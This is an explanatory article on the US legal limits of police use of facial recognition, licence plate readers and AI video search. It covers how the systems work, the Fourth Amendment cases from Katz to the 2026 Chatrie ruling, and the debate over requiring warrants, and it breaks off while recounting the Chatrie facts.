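# Legal limits on AI analysis of facial recognition and camera surveillance, and the case for requiring warrants

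## How camera networks identify and track people, and what a warrant requires

Facial recognition, licence plate readers and video analytics all turn camera images into searchable records. Facial recognition converts a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. A licence plate reader logs the plate, time and place of each passing vehicle, and often the vehicle's appearance. Video analytics detects, labels and tracks people, objects and events. Police in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom use such tools under laws that mostly predate the tools.

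Much of the legal dispute concerns warrants, which give a judge's advance permission for a search. American police have not generally needed a warrant to watch a public street. Whether they should need one to search a computer's record of that street depends partly on what the software does and partly on how courts define "search".

### From a video frame to a match

A frame from a camera above a road junction might show a white van, a cyclist and a man in a red hat. A computer stores the frame as a grid of coloured points, or pixels. Detection software finds regions of the grid that resemble objects it has learned to recognise, draws a box round each one and labels it "van", "bicycle", "person" or "hat". *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the Texas Law Review, uses doors to explain how the software learns. Engineers feed an algorithm millions of labelled pictures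 of doors until it can recognise the pattern of edges, where light pixels meet dark ones, that doors have in common. Tracking software then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that it can follow the van as a single object and record its path and the time at each point.

The article describes every such recognition as a search through stored pictures, and its legal argument relies on that description, which is imprecise. A trained neural network applies numerical weights learned in training and does not go back to the training pictures. Software searches stored records in the ordinary sense when it compares a plate or a face with a list, or when an officer queries a database of past footage.

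In the simpler case of license plates, the software crops the plate out of the image and converts its characters into text. The system then compares the text with "hot lists" of stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to people of interest to the police, according to *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which the Washington privacy group EPIC filed in a lawsuit over plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia. The brief says that officers usually receive an alert in real time if there is a match, and that the photograph and its details go into a database either way. It adds that Virginia law allows police to keep them there for 21 days by default, and for longer if they bear on an investigation.

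Facial recognition software finds the face in an image, corrects for its tilt and computes a template, typically a few hundred numbers, so that similar faces get similar numbers. Older systems measured the distances between eyes, nose and mouth, while newer ones use neural networks that learn which features to encode. Two photographs of the same person almost never produce identical templates, because the light, angle and image quality differ. The software therefore calculates a similarity score and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more real ones. Setting the threshold is a policy decision, even when an engineer makes it, because it determines which mistake is more likely.

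The number of false matches depends on how many comparisons the software makes as well as on the threshold. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a one-to-one comparison between the face in front of it and a single stored template. Police identification software makes a one-to-many comparison, checking one face against every template in a database. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. That rate is excellent for a phone, but searching a database of ten million people for a man who is not in it would return about ten strangers on average. If 50,000 people a day walk past a camera linked to a list of 5,000 wanted people, the software makes 250 million comparisons and, at the same rate, produces about 250 false matches a day. A large system therefore needs a far stricter threshold than a phone does, and it will miss more of the people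 it is meant to find. Actual error rates vary with the software, the images and the people in them.

In live facial recognition, police draw up a watchlist of people to look for, and software compares every passer-by with that list as the camera films them. When it finds a possible match, the software alerts a nearby officer, who decides whether to stop the person. The great majority of the people it scans are not on the watchlist.

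Retrospective facial recognition tries to identify a person after an event from a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software compares that image with a database, which may contain custody photographs. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes the usual output as a selection of close matches. Some systems return a fixed number of candidates however low the scores are, so there is a top candidate even when the right person is not in the database. For this reason, police guidance commonly treats a result as a lead for further investigation, not as an identification.

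Other searches identify people less directly. A license plate leads through vehicle records to the registered owner, who may not have been driving. A search by a vehicle's appearance can find a blue hatchback with a roof rack even if the plate is hidden, but it may return forty of them. Clothing is even less reliable because people can change it, but a clothing search needs no database of names and works on people whose faces the camera never captured. A search by description can also reveal someone's identity if the software tracks them home, since the location where a person sleeps is usually enough to work out who they are, according to the article.

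### Searching footage with a typed sentence

Until recently, an officer searching video by description had to choose from built-in labels for things that engineers had laboriously trained the software to recognize. The searches could still be quite specific. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case.

With vision-language models, users are no longer confined to a menu. These models take in both images and ordinary language, and they build on the same technology as chatbots. One common design learns from enormous numbers of captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar numerical codes. To search footage, the software converts the officer's sentence into a code and ranks the stored images by how closely their codes match it. Other designs take an image and a question and generate an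 answer in words. Stanley observes that such a model might find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.

Police can therefore search footage for things they had not thought to look for when the camera recorded it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes one plate reader company's own example of a search phrase, "white F-150 with a ladder in the back." This is a reverse search, which starts from a description, a place or a time and returns vehicles or people the police did not previously suspect, whereas a traditional inquiry starts from a suspect and looks for evidence. By Stanley's early estimate, having a commercial model analyse video cost roughly ten cents an hour, a small fraction of what a police force pays someone to watch it.

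The models make mistakes, particularly in counting things and judging where objects are relative to one another. Ranking images also causes a problem similar to the one with lists of faces, because some image always matches the sentence most closely, even if the thing described was never in front of a camera.

### Police centres and the size of the networks

A single camera covers only one place, so tracking a person requires many cameras and a way to search them together. In American cities, police usually do this in a real-time crime centre, a control room that gathers video and other data. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* reports that Chicago's police have access to more than 32,000 linked cameras. Officers in these centres can watch live feeds, search recordings after a crime, or have software alert them to something unusual, such as movement in an empty park at two in the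 morning.

These networks differ from older closed-circuit television in how police can search recordings. An officer could always rewind a tape to the time of a robbery, but with analytics the officer can also pick out a suspect and follow that person backwards from camera to camera. The article describes a case in which an actor reported an assault in Chicago that no camera had filmed. Detectives identified two men by using public and private cameras, along with video from inside a vehicle, to trace their movements to where they had been beforehand. Some products can also superimpose people from different hours in a single picture, so that an analyst can review a long recording quickly.

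Much of the footage comes from cameras the police do not own. Fusus, a system sold by the police equipment company Axon, combines city cameras, body cameras, dashboard cameras and the cameras of businesses that choose to join with emergency calls and gunshot detectors. According to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), just over 100 law enforcement agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has since more than doubled. A captain in Oklahoma City told NPR that without such software, analysts might have to work across 40 separate systems. In South Carolina, a sheriff's office said it had combined city footage with license plate data to find a man who shot an officer.

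Plate readers make up the largest of these networks that anyone has tried to count. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, has between 90,000 and 100,000 cameras on public roads and reads about 20 billion plates a month, according to company figures reported in The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* in July 2026. The United States has roughly 300 million registered vehicles, so that averages more than 60 reads per vehicle each month, though a car in a city with many cameras will be read far more often than one on a farm.

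Later counts are higher. *The Staggering Number Of Flock Cameras That Dot US Highways* (Sherman, 2026) put the number at 104,883 in September, across 49 states and mostly in cities. A week later, *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (DeFlock The USA, 2026), from a site that campaigns against Flock, used a researcher's dataset to count 123,638 cameras in service and 15,807 acoustic sensors. The site's newest figure, in *120,000 Plate Readers* (DeFlock The USA, 2026), dates from 5 December. There is no official count, as Rawlins-Wilson (2026) pointed out in *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, but every recent estimate is above 100,000.

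The cameras also do more than read plates. According to EPIC, the Flock system can stream live video, show which other vehicles were travelling with a given car, and use a car's past journeys to estimate where it will go next. EPIC adds that officers can now connect a vehicle to its owner's address, workplace and relatives. EPIC is arguing for one side in litigation, but it cites the court record for the tracking functions it lists.

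*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* found no federal, state or local legislation governing the use of real-time crime centres, although some places regulate plate readers or facial recognition separately. In November 2026 an independent auditor recommended that Seattle police get a warrant before using the city's centre to track people, according to *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (2026). Where no statute applies, the main limits on American police are their own policies and the Constitution.

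### When police conduct counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A warrant requires probable cause, a sworn statement, and a particular description of the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. The amendment binds the government and not private companies, so it doesn't apply when a shopkeeper reviews the shop's own footage.

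For a long time, courts asked mainly whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. That changed in 1967 with *Katz v. United States*. Federal agents who suspected Charles Katz of illegal gambling had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded his end of his calls. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass and that anyone could see him in it. The Court replied that Katz had sought to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye, and held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" (excerpts from the National Constitution Center).

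Courts now use the test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion in that case. A person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. When the government intrudes on such an expectation, it conducts a search, even if it touches no property. Physically intruding on property also still counts as a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court found a search because police had attached a GPS tracker to a car.

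The *Katz* majority also wrote that what a person "knowingly exposes to the public" has no Fourth Amendment protection, but that what a person seeks to keep private may have it, even in a place open to others. This makes camera cases hard. A driver exposes a number plate to everyone on the road, but no bystander could put together a month of the driver's journeys. The Court had no occasion in 1967 to consider whether the driver knowingly exposes those as well.

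In every Fourth Amendment case, a court asks whether there was a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. If there was no search, the police need neither a warrant nor a reason. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court answered only the first question. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then further movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that the police had carried out a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in records of where their phones have been. It sent the question of whether the search was reasonable back to the lower court.

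The ruling concerned phones, and how far it applies to cameras is disputed. But the Court also restated a principle that applies to any technology: whether something is a search does not depend on what it turns up, since officers cannot know that in advance.

### What a warrant must contain

When officers search for evidence of a crime, the search is generally reasonable only if they have a warrant from a neutral magistrate, a judicial officer with no part in the investigation. The magistrate must first find probable cause, which Supreme Court precedent describes as a "fair probability" that evidence will be found in the place searched. This standard requires less than proof, and the Court has declined to reduce it to a formula. But the officer must show both that the material is likely to be in that place and that it is likely to help catch or convict an offender.

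The warrant must also be particular. Justia's *Particularity* quotes the classic statement of this rule, that "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant" about what to take. The rule aims to prevent general warrants, which let officials search wherever they like. In surveillance cases, courts consider how wide an area and how long a period the search covers, as well as the technology involved.

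A warrant to search a house can give an address and list the things to look for. It is harder to specify the limits of a search through a database of everyone's movements, as the *Chatrie* warrant shows. That warrant fixed an area and an hour for the first batch of data, but it offered little guidance on how officers would choose which users to examine more closely, beyond a promise that they would "attempt to narrow down the list". Justice Jackson, in a concurrence that Justice Sotomayor joined, would have held that this left the later stages without proper judicial control. According to her opinion, officers at first asked for the additional data on all 19 users and cut the number only because Google insisted.

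Police can search without a warrant in an emergency, when the need is so compelling that doing so is objectively reasonable. The Supreme Court stated in *Chatrie* that its decision leaves this exception intact, and lower courts have accepted it in cases of bomb threats, active shootings and child abductions. Even under a strict warrant rule, officers who have to find an abducted child's captor within the hour would have a strong argument for searching without a warrant.

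### What happens when police break the rules

The usual remedy for an unconstitutional search is suppression, which bars the prosecution from using the evidence at trial. Judges call this the exclusionary rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Davis v. United States* explains that the rule is meant to deter violations. Courts apply it only where the deterrence is appreciable and outweighs the harm to the justice system. The rule does little for people whose records the police search but who are never charged.

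The largest exception covers good faith. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court held that evidence is admissible if officers reasonably relied on a magistrate's warrant that later proves invalid. Two later cases widened the exception. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn but not removed from its computer records. The Court admitted the evidence because the error was isolated negligence. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), it admitted a gun from an unconstitutional search because the officers had followed binding precedent at the time. The same reasoning could keep evidence from past plate searches admissible where an appeals court had approved them, even if the Supreme Court later required a warrant.

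State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one, but states do not always move in that direction. North Carolina's courts had refused since 1988 to recognise a good-faith exception under the state constitution, until the state's supreme court reversed that position in 2025 (Dixon, 2026, *The Good Faith Exception*).

The good-faith exception may well decide Chatrie's own case. The trial judge thought that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under that exception. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will apply again, so Chatrie would not benefit from the important ruling he won for others. Police who search a camera network without a warrant cannot rely on *Leon* in the same way, because no magistrate approved the search.

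European law regulates the processing of personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal basis, even if the camera was in a public street. Police must therefore justify recording, storing and comparing images, whether or not an American court would consider any of this a search. They face stricter conditions for biometric data such as face templates.

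## The view that searching footage of public places needs no warrant

American police forces, their lawyers and the companies that sell them cameras mostly hold that running a query through footage of public streets is not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. If they are right, the amendment does not apply, and most of the remaining limits are up to legislatures and police chiefs. Most courts that have ruled on license plate readers agree with them. The position rests largely on United States v. Knotts, a 1983 Supreme Court decision that police did not conduct a search when they used a beeper to track a car on public roads.

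### What drivers expose to public view

Justice Rehnquist described the facts of *United States v. Knotts* (1983) in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court. The chemical company 3M had warned Minnesota investigators that a former employee was stealing chemicals useful for making illegal drugs. Officers found that he was now buying similar chemicals from a supplier in Minneapolis. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper, a radio transmitter that gives off regular signals, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform and followed the drum after he bought it. An accomplice took the drum into Wisconsin and began driving evasively, so the officers gave up the visual pursuit. They also lost the signal, but about an hour later a receiver in a helicopter picked it up at a cabin belonging to a man called Knotts. The officers watched the cabin on and off for three days, obtained a warrant and found a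 drug laboratory inside.

The officers had no warrant for the beeper, but all nine justices voted against Knotts. Rehnquist wrote that people driving on public roads cannot reasonably expect their journeys to be private. The driver had shown his route, his stops and his destination "to anyone who wanted to look." A police car could have followed him all the way, so Rehnquist thought it made no difference that the officers had lost sight of him and relied on the beeper's radio signal.

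Three years later, in *New York v. Class* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the vehicle identification number, which the law requires cars to display. A New York police officer had reached into a stopped car to move papers covering the number, and saw a gun. Justice O'Connor wrote that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in an object that the law requires to be in plain view, and that the outside of a car "is thrust into the public eye". The City of Norfolk's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) applies this to license plates to defend the Virginia city's plate readers against a challenge by two residents. It also quotes a federal judge who had upheld the use of Flock cameras in Richmond and thought that drivers have "come to expect the public surveillance of our vehicle".

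That last point is weak, because a government could then abolish privacy on the roads by putting up more cameras. *Class* is harder to answer. AEI's *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* objects that the state compels drivers to show a plate and then collects that information. Coin Center's *Flock is different* adds that people can leave a phone at home but cannot lawfully hide a plate, and that millions of them have to drive. These objections make it harder to say that drivers volunteer their movements, but they don't make the plate number itself private. However, *Class* concerned a number that an officer read once, and the Court did not consider whether the state may keep a record of everywhere it has seen that number. The Court also held that reaching into the car was a search, although a reasonable one.

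No general law requires pedestrians to show their faces, so *Class* gives less support to facial recognition. The police can cite *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice samples, in which the Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect his face to be "a mystery to the world". Strangers on a street can see a person's face, but they seldom learn who the person is.

### Footage in the hands of companies

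Police get much of their footage from shops, landlords and homeowners. For those recordings they have a further argument, the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The doctrine comes from two U.S. Supreme Court cases of the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller*, prosecutors had subpoenaed a customer's bank records, and the Court found that he had no protected interest in the cheques and deposit slips he had handed to his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), Baltimore police investigating a robbery had the telephone company record the numbers that a suspect dialled from home. The Court held that the suspect had conveyed those numbers to the company and "assumed the risk" that it would pass them on.

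By this reasoning, a shop's customers take the risk that the shopkeeper will give the recording to a detective. But a bank customer chooses a bank and fills in a deposit slip, while someone who walks past a doorbell camera has no dealings with its owner and may never notice the camera. The Court has also stopped applying the doctrine to everything a company holds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been, and *Chatrie* extended protection to Google's location data. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (Bondank-Harmon, Skorup and Cavedon, 2026), which introduces a Cato Institute brief in the case, argues that the Court has refined the *Knotts* analysis as well.

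The doctrine gives little support for warrantless searches of the largest plate reader network. Agencies "exclusively own their data", according to Flock Safety's white paper *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025, updated August 2026), so the police are searching their own files on the company's servers. The doctrine matters more for cameras that private owners choose to share, such as the about 40 that Norfolk's police can use in addition to their own.

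### Doing faster what an officer could do anyway

An officer may stand at a junction, write down plates and check them against a list of stolen cars. Software does the same work faster, but on this view the speed makes no constitutional difference. Rehnquist wrote in *Knotts*, "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". He also relied on *Smith*, where the suspect had conceded that he had no claim to privacy in a number he gave to a human operator. The Court in *Smith* saw no reason to reach a different result "because the telephone company has decided to automate".

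A Washington state appeals court reasoned similarly in *State v. Simonson* in January 2026. As Flock Safety summarises the ruling, a plate reader's photograph is equivalent to an officer noting a plate and running a routine check, and the number of photographs makes no constitutional difference. Judge Sentelle of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had made the same point during the litigation that became *United States v. Jones*. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero."

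The comparison with an officer works well for a single plate check but not for a whole database. To match Norfolk's network by hand, the city would have to post someone at each of its 75 camera sites day and night, which would take 225 eight-hour shifts a day, not counting the time needed to search their notes. Police forces never did this because they could not afford to. Justice Alito made the same point in his separate opinion in *Jones*, where he wrote that devices like GPS trackers make long-term monitoring "relatively easy and cheap".

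Software also allows police to trace the past movements of someone they had no interest in at the time. The officers in *Knotts* had picked their suspect before they hid the beeper. A detective with a plate database can pick a suspect today and look up where that person drove two weeks ago, which was impossible with a physical tail. The highest court in Massachusetts relied on this difference in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Automated License Plate Readers, the Mosaic Theory, and the Fourth Amendment*. The US Supreme Court raised it again in *Chatrie*, and WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) quotes the Court's phrase about reconstructing movements "at the click of a button".

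Sentelle's arithmetic assumes that information adds up the way numbers do, but while one sighting of a car near a cancer clinic reveals almost nothing, a sighting every Tuesday for two months reveals a good deal. *Knotts* also left this question open. The defendant had warned that police would be able to watch any citizen around the clock without a judge's knowledge, and Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, there would be "time enough then" to decide whether different principles should apply.

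### A moment, not a journey

Camera companies and city lawyers prefer a narrower argument. They accept that comprehensive tracking might be a search but deny that their cameras do it. Flock describes its records as "discrete, point-in-time observations" of vehicles, not people. A photograph of a rear plate does not show who was driving or where the trip began or ended.

The City of Norfolk's lawyers supported this with figures. The city has 176 cameras, each of which works best within 40 to 70 feet and photographs traffic in one direction. Together they cover 0.1138 percent of the city's roads, or about two miles out of more than 1,700. Vehicles in the records appeared on average once every two days. The two residents drove more than most, and the cameras photographed one's vehicle about twice a day and the other's about three times, compared with 101 locations a day in the *Carpenter* phone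 records. Same-day photographs of the residents' vehicles were on average more than two miles and nearly an hour apart, and the lawyers pointed out that a driver could have visited hundreds of places in between. They added that the residents' own experts had not been able to use the data to find any place or person they did not already know about.

The trial judge accepted the argument in January 2026, and the residents have since taken their case to the federal appeals court (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026, *Opening Brief of Appellants*).

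These figures are good, except the one about road length. The city put its cameras at busy intersections, near freeway ramps and on the main routes in and out, so they must catch far more than 0.1 percent of journeys. Two or three photographs a day also add up to about 40 to 60 dated locations over the 21 days that Norfolk keeps them. EPIC (2026) responds to the "vehicles, not people" argument by saying that police combine plate records with other data to infer who the drivers are. Most cars have only a few regular drivers, which narrows the possibilities.

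A bigger difficulty is that the argument holds only while the cameras remain sparse. Wheeler's *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant* quotes the Norfolk judge, who thought that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but "not today". Norfolk's officers also have only Flock's basic software and cannot search for a person by name or appearance. The argument is much weaker for a city like Chicago, which has a far denser network of linked video cameras.

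### Leads before probable cause

Detectives often start with very little, perhaps a witness who saw a grey car pull away. A warrant requires probable cause, and if detectives need camera footage to establish it, requiring a warrant to search that footage would stop many investigations at the outset. *Knotts* seems to fit this pattern, since the officers used the beeper to find the cabin before they applied for a warrant to enter it. Flock cites a Fourth of July shooting in Rantoul, Illinois, that injured five people. The company says police used its data to identify a second suspect in 14 minutes.

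Much of the circularity disappears because probable cause to search a place is different from probable cause to arrest a person. A magistrate needs only a fair probability that the records contain evidence of the shooting, even if nobody yet knows who fired the gun. If the shooting happened beside a camera at five past nine, the footage from the surrounding minutes is an obvious place to look. Police obtained the *Chatrie* warrant on roughly that basis, without a suspect, although whether such a warrant is specific enough is a separate problem. In *Knotts*, too, the officers had the tip from 3M and had watched the chemicals change hands before they used the beeper, so they might well have persuaded a magistrate at that stage.

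The argument is stronger when police have a vague suspicion about a person and no known time or place, for example after an anonymous tip that someone is driving drugs between two cities. Chief Justice Gants of Massachusetts proposed a solution in his separate opinion in *McCarthy*. For a modest query, police would need a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. They would need a warrant only for a more revealing query. Norfolk's officers already have to enter a basis for reasonable suspicion before every query, so they could show that basis to a judge.

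Some queries do not concern a crime. Police in Taylorville, Illinois, used Flock alerts from neighbouring towns to find a missing elderly person. No magistrate could have found probable cause of an offence there, so a strict warrant rule would need an exception for missing people in cases that the existing emergency exception did not cover. Warrants also take time. In Rantoul, applying to a judge would have taken some, and quite possibly all, of those 14 minutes.

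### A line that officers can see in advance

If one look at a car is lawful without a warrant but a month of looks may not be, police begin to need a warrant at some point in between. Under the mosaic theory, many lawful observations can together form a search. *A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law review article, defines the theory as the view that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "certain quantities of information", even where they have none in the separate parts. Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, gives the example of police tracking a car without a warrant, which might be lawful for three minutes but not for three months.

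A federal appeals court introduced the theory in 2010, when it held that 28 days of GPS tracking amounted to a search. The Supreme Court decided the same case, *Jones*, on the ground of physical trespass, but five justices signed separate opinions that favoured some version of the theory. Orin Kerr, the law professor who named it, thinks courts should reject it.

Kerr (2012) points out in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts had always examined police work one step at a time. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then copies the number down, a court considers the moving and the copying separately. Under the mosaic theory, a judge must decide which steps to group together, over what period, and whether to combine the work of different officers and different technologies. Kerr asks what would happen if the limit were seven days of tracking and police tracked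 a car for ten. A court might exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three, and it would have to decide what to do about a crime police discovered on day two. He also cites a real heroin case in which three conspirators shared three cars and police tracked each car for a different length of time. It is far from clear which of the three men could object to which tracking. Kerr expects that police will be using other technology by the time courts settle such questions.

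Kerr's best example is *McCarthy*. Massachusetts police had set an alert for a suspected heroin dealer's car on the two bridges to Cape Cod, and for two and a half months they were notified each time it crossed. The court adopted the mosaic theory and said that using enough cameras in enough places would amount to a search. It held that four cameras on two bridges were not enough, and declined to say how many would be. Writing at The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr imagined an officer who asks a database where a car has been for the past ten days. The database might return ten sightings from two cameras or 1,000 sightings from 300 cameras. Under the Massachusetts test, the officer would learn whether the query needed a warrant only after running it.

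This objection is serious, and police have as much reason to worry about it as defendants do, but it does not show that queries should need no warrant. Kerr wants a fixed rule, and he wrote that the right rule might treat looking up plate data as always a search or as never one. The objection also applies to the cities and companies whose defence is that their coverage is sparse. That defence also depends on judging how much data the cameras collect in total, so a police chief who buys another 50 cameras cannot tell from it whether officers now need warrants.

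A court could avoid some of the trouble by looking at what the officer asks for instead of what comes back. The officer in Kerr's example knows before running the query that it covers ten days and every camera in the network. Gants thought this kind of information essential, and wanted police to keep a record of each query so that a court could see whether it had covered four cameras or a thousand. The principle in *Chatrie* that results do not decide whether something is a search also supports this approach.

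Judges or legislators would still have to choose the time thresholds. The law professor Christopher Slobogin has proposed thresholds such as 20 minutes and 48 hours, though Kerr notes that Slobogin meant them for a statute, not as a reading of the Constitution. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes an attempt by computer scientists and lawyers to use experiments to find the point at which a mosaic forms. Kerr also criticised that attempt. A Cato Institute commentator called Kerr's objections "quite forceful" but still concluded that courts would need some kind of mosaic approach, because technology keeps making such monitoring easier.

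### Limits that supporters accept

Most defenders of warrantless queries want some rules. Norfolk's lawyers relied heavily on a 2025 Virginia law that limits how police use plate data. Police may consult the data only for criminal investigations with reasonable suspicion of a crime, for cases involving trafficking or missing or endangered people, or for alerts about things like stolen cars. The law also generally bars sharing the data with federal and out-of-state agencies and requires an audit every 30 days. Norfolk's officers must also enter a case number and an offence type with each query. They need a supervisor's approval to add a plate to a custom alert list, and that approval expires after 21 days.

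Flock deletes records after 30 days by default and keeps a permanent log of searches. After the Norfolk ruling, Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) called retention limits and clear policies "central to ensuring constitutional compliance over time". In *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology* (2026), Goldsticker, Flock's head of litigation, used Virginia's 21-day limit to distinguish plate readers from Google's far longer records. Charles Fain Lehman's *In Defense of Flock* also favours regulation over bans. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* replied to Lehman that police should need a warrant to query the data.

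If prompt deletion helps to make Norfolk's system constitutional, slower deletion must weaken the case for other systems. The same Norfolk filing lists states that let police keep plate data for much longer, including Vermont at 18 months and Georgia at 30 months. Audits are also limited, because a police official reads the log after the query, whereas a magistrate would decide before it. A reviewer can easily spot a query with no stated reason but may well miss a false reason that sounds plausible.

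Norfolk's lawyers made another concession, probably unintentionally. They argued that the two residents had no right to sue because nobody had ever looked up their plates, and that police learn about a person's movements only when an officer runs a query. Supporters of a warrant requirement could use the same argument to say that officers should need a judge's approval before running one.

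## The view that AI analysis of a camera network is a search that needs a warrant

People who want judges to control camera searches think that using software to look up where someone went last week is a Fourth Amendment search, even if that person never left the public streets. They generally accept that a police officer may watch a street, in person or on a screen.

Supporters of this view rely on three Supreme Court decisions about location tracking: *United States v. Jones*, *Carpenter v. United States* and *Chatrie v. United States*. None of these was about cameras, and the most recent opinion, *Chatrie*, contains passages that help each side.

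### Jones and the privacy of public journeys

Police attached a GPS device to Antoine Jones's car and tracked his movements for 28 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*, prosecutors used his trips to a stash house to tie him to a drug conspiracy. He received a life sentence, but an appeals court held that police had obtained the evidence unlawfully.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Jones, but for different reasons. Justice Scalia wrote for five of them that attaching the GPS device to Jones's car was a physical intrusion on his property. That reasoning doesn't cover a camera on a pole, which doesn't touch anyone's property. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, relied instead on Jones's expectation of privacy. Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately to agree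 that long-term tracking also violates privacy. Five justices therefore accepted the privacy argument, and the Court's later decisions build on Alito's and Sotomayor's opinions.

Alito relied largely on the fact that police had always been free to follow a car for a month but rarely did, because it took so many officers. People therefore reasonably expected that police would not "secretly monitor and catalogue every single movement" of their cars. Alito thought following someone briefly on public roads was consistent with that expectation, but four weeks of GPS tracking was not. Sotomayor was worried about short-term tracking too. She listed trips that almost anyone would consider private, such as those to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a criminal defence lawyer or a motel that rents by the hour.

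A driver makes all of those trips on public roads, where anyone can see the car, so *Jones* is probably the best precedent for a warrant rule for cameras. However, the five justices were split between two opinions, and the tracking had lasted four weeks.

### Carpenter and the exception for security cameras

Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a string of Radio Shack robberies. Records from his phone companies showed which cell sites his phone had connected to and placed him near the robberies. Investigators obtained the records with a court order, not a warrant. According to the official summary on FindLaw, the order required only "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than probable cause. It directed one company to produce seven days of records, while another company handed over 127 days.

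In 2018 Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records covered everyone with a phone, so police could choose a suspect after a crime and then look back at where that person had been. Roberts wrote that any such suspect had in effect been "tailed every moment of every day". The locations were rough, placing Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. A camera locates a person far more precisely, although it records that person far less often.

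Roberts also wrote that the decision did not "call into question conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras." The Court was only leaving those tools alone, though cities quote the sentence as if it approved their networks. The sentence's scope depends largely on what counts as "conventional". In 2018, a shop camera that recorded over its tape every week was clearly conventional, and a citywide system that answers typed questions was not. Plate readers are harder to classify, because many American police forces already had them by then.

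Alito (2018) dissented in *Carpenter v. United States* for reasons that would also defeat most claims about cameras. He distinguished officers entering private premises to go through someone's papers from an order telling a company to look through its own records. He argued that only the first was a search as the founding generation understood the word, and that courts had been ordering people to produce documents for centuries. He also objected that Carpenter was challenging a search of someone else's property. The same objection applies to a pedestrian who challenges a search of the city's own video.

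### The robbery and the three-step warrant in Chatrie

On 20 May 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000 and threatening her family. He pulled out a gun, made the manager open a safe, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. Police found no other clues to his identity. In June they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were inside a mapped area at a given time.

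They wanted data from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had turned on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, usually to within 20 metres, and could even estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google had received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and received more than 11,000 in 2020. It had worked out a standard procedure with law enforcement, and the Virginia warrant followed it, as the Supreme Court described:

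1. Google would supply location data, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m.
2. Police would try to shorten the list. For the phones they kept, Google would supply locations from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., including places outside the circle.
3. Police would try to shorten the list again, and Google would supply the names, email addresses and phone numbers of the users who remained.

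The first step produced 19 users, the second nine and the third three. One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. He pleaded guilty but appealed the use of the data. A panel of the federal appeals court held that there had been no search, because he had voluntarily exposed only two hours of his movements to Google. The full court reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

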